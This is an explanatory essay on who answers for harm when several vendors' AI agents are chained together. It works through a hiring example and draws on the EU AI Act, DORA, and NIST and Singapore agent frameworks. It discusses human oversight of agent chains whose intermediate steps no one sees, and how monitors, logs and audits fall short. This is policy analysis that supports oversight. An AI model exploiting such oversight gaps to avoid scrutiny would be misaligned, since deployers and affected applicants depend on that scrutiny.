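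The distributor could also become a provider by accident. Suppose vendor K sells its agent as a general document reader. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives such a product a high-risk purpose, such as hiring, becomes its provider and takes on duties such as risk management and technical documentation. Vendor K would then have to provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a vendor that never meant its product for hiring, but it could leave the distributor without the information it needs to fulfil a provider's duties. The distributor should check each product's stated purpose before connecting it to a hiring process.

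Logs raise a similar problem. Deployers must keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Providers' duty to keep logs has the same limit, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If vendor K's model developer holds the only record of a step, the distributor and vendor K may both have no duty to keep it. Authorities can demand a provider's logs, but the Act doesn't give deployers that right.

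According to the compliance site Blue Note Logic, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. With three providers, the hiring manager would have to work out whose agent was at fault or notify all of them.

### Steps that no person sees

Article 14 works best when a system shows a person one result at a time. Nannini and colleagues examine chains of agents that delegate to one another without anyone seeing their intermediate outputs. In the hiring example, the manager can override the ranking but never sees the summary that distorted it. They find no validated method for judging whether oversight stays proportionate to the risk along such a chain. They leave open whether Article 14 allows supervision through later audits or whether legislators would have to amend it. The July amendment did not change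 Article 14.

Nannini and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is not enough when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. To avoid a bottleneck, they propose that software hold only the steps that depend on a doubtful one. If a summary doesn't match its CV, the system would hold that applicant's rejection and let the other 399 applications continue. This requires links between the vendors' records so that vendor M's agent can identify which rejections depend on which summaries.

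The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already limits what the distributor can do. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people, and 380 automatic rejections would probably qualify. A manager who approved them all with one click would add little oversight.

Technical standards could eventually explain how to comply. Once the EU lists a European standard, vendors that follow it can presume they meet the part of the Act it covers. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system. The draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias and cases where a person cannot intervene in real time. None of its headings mentions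 systems built from several vendors' products.

International guidance is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) went to a vote as a draft in November 2025, and the German comment period closed in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues write that the draft assumes one bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. The draft also contains advice rather than requirements, so a vendor that followed it would not be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

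### How financial firms get information from suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) reaches further down the supply chain. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and covers the technology services they buy. A firm that outsources a service remains fully responsible for its own compliance, and the law specifies what its contracts must contain.

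Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts and gives it to regulators on request. For services that support critical or important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors those services depend on. Suppose a bank uses vendor K's agent to decide how much credit to offer the distributor. Part of its register might look like this:

| Place in the chain | Company | Service |
|---|---|---|
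| 1 | Vendor K | Credit agent |
| 2 | Model developer | Language model |
| 3 | Cloud company | Servers that run the model |

For such functions, the contract must give rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents, to the bank, its regulator and an auditor the bank appoints. It must also require vendor K to help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance, and to keep providing the service during a transition if the bank leaves. Vendor K therefore cannot refuse these terms if it wants banks as customers.

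European regulators also directly supervise the suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector. They published their first list of these suppliers in November 2025. A critical supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

DORA would help the bank find out which companies its credit agent depends on, but the register does not record what the agent does. Audit rights are also a slow way to find errors. An auditor who visits in March may find a misread field that has been distorting credit decisions since January, so the bank still needs live logs. The bank also has no DORA rights against a customer's agent that negotiates with the bank's agent.

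### Official work on agent standards

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST named three problems: long and opaque chains of decisions, unexpected behaviour when agents coordinate, and long-running agents that are practically impossible to watch in real time. A request for comments in January had covered topics including malicious instructions, corrupted data and identity management. NIST's standards are generally voluntary. Its work on identity could help show whose agent acted, but an identity standard would not require a vendor to give a customer the agent's logs.

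In early 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the first national framework specifically for agentic AI. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, for example by restricting its tools and permissions, and to keep people meaningfully accountable. It recommends approval points for important actions and a clear division of duties between the organisation and its outside suppliers. The framework is voluntary too, so the distributor would have to persuade each vendor to accept that division of duties in a contract.

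### Contract terms that close the gap

The distributor could ask all its vendors for five terms. The periods are suggestions:

| Term | What to ask for | How it would help in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls within an hour, kept for at least a year | The manager can compare a rejected applicant's CV with the summary |
| Notice of model changes | Two weeks' warning and the option to stay on the old version meanwhile | The distributor can repeat its tests first |
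| Incident notice | A report within 24 hours, including faults that other customers find | Another employer may notice the missing parental leave first |
| Stop rights | Power to hold outgoing actions within a minute without losing records | Rejections wait while the manager investigates |
| Joint tests | Test copies of the agents and vendor staff to help, twice a year | The whole chain runs on invented applicants |

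The joint test needs careful design because nobody can try every path through the agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With four tools and eight steps, that is 4⁸, or 65,536. The distributor could instead write 25 pairs of CVs that differ only in a period of parental leave. If the CVs with leave consistently rank lower, the distributor has found the fault without having to inspect the agents' reasoning.

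The supplier in the glove order is not the distributor's vendor, so the terms would have to be narrower. The supplier could agree to report incidents, define its delivery dates and hold an order that a buyer disputes.

Some agents find tools or other agents while they work. Nannini and colleagues note that nobody can sign an agreement with a supplier that the agent has yet to choose. The AI Act only encourages such suppliers to cooperate. For hiring, the distributor should limit its agents to tools from companies that have accepted its terms.

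### Why small deployers may not get these terms

A large bank can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a small distributor usually gets a vendor's standard terms. The vendor may have good reason to refuse requests for joint tests. If it had 5,000 customers and gave each one two days of staff time twice a year, it would need 20,000 working days a year, the work of about 90 full-time employees. Log access costs much less per customer once built, so small deployers should ask for that first. A vendor that rents its language model cannot promise more notice of a change than the model's developer gives it.

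Small deployers could share the cost, for example through an industry association that tests popular combinations of agents once and gives all its members the results. DORA's detailed rules already let financial firms pool audits of a common supplier. The AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend model contract terms, but only for providers and their suppliers, so small deployers would need a similar set. The EU's Data Act makes some unfair terms on data access unenforceable when one company imposes them on another. This may help a customer get copies of its own data, but it is less clear that those copies would include an agent's internal records.

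The easiest solution may be to buy fewer separate products. If the distributor bought the hiring agents as one system from vendor L, vendor L would have to negotiate with vendors K and M and explain the complete system. The distributor would have less choice, however, and would depend more on one company.

### Many hands and the nearest person

Contracts can settle who pays for a fault without settling who deserves blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In the hiring case, each person who contributed made a defensible choice. Somebody at vendor K chose the summary format, somebody at vendor L chose the weights, a buyer at the distributor connected the products, and a manager trusted the list.

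Better records can help show who acted carelessly, but they can't identify anyone at fault if every contribution was reasonable. Even then, the rejected applicant has lost a fair chance at a job, and somebody should have to explain why and put it right.

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame and protect the system and its makers, even when the operator had little control.

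A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen, although the operator was partly at fault. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but that was switched off while Uber's software drove. Federal investigators criticised both Uber's safety procedures and the operator. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

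Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink that Article 14 could make the overseer a "liability sponge" for failures that person could not realistically prevent. If investigators of the glove shortage asked why nobody noticed the date, the distributor's shift supervisor would be an obvious person to blame.

### One principal or several

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to hold somebody answerable without asking them to watch every action. A "principal", the person on whose behalf the agent acts, sets in advance the rules, limits and values the agent works within, and the conditions under which it must ask for help. After the agent has acted, the principal inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and improves the rules. The principal remains answerable for harm even when not at fault,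 because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Their main example is a research-group leader whose agent handles professional correspondence. The leader decides what the agent may do, can inspect what it did and can change the rules. The case for making the leader answerable depends on one person having all three powers. It weakens when the hiring manager controls the job criteria, vendor K controls the summaries, vendor L controls the ranking and none of them can inspect the whole chain. Each could have taken some precautions, but only a joint test would have shown them which ones they needed.

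Baum and colleagues recognise that failures can start in different places, such as the principal's instructions, the agent's compliance or the later inspection. Extending their account to several vendors would also require a rule for who resolves conflicts between the vendors' instructions and who must look for faults between their products. Without such a rule, three principals could each inspect their own agent and all miss the parental leave.

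### Why name one person anyway

Naming one person to answer for the system can be useful even if several companies contributed to the harm. Somebody has to ask for the missing logs, arrange the joint test and answer the applicant's letter. If the companies share that job, each can reasonably expect another to do it. The named person can answer for the system without taking all the blame, by explaining what happened, correcting it and pursuing the vendors for their share.

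British banking shows how to hold individuals responsible without simply punishing the nearest employee. Since 2016, banks have had to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. Regulators can penalise a manager for a breach in his or her area only if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The person responsible therefore has power over budgets and contracts, and a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong.

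IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks for more than an organisation chart as proof of oversight: a named reviewer's decision authority, the events that trigger intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The distributor should therefore name the executive who signs the vendors' contracts, and let the shift supervisor and the hiring manager record in writing what they cannot see. If the executive then leaves those gaps open, an inquiry can start with that decision.
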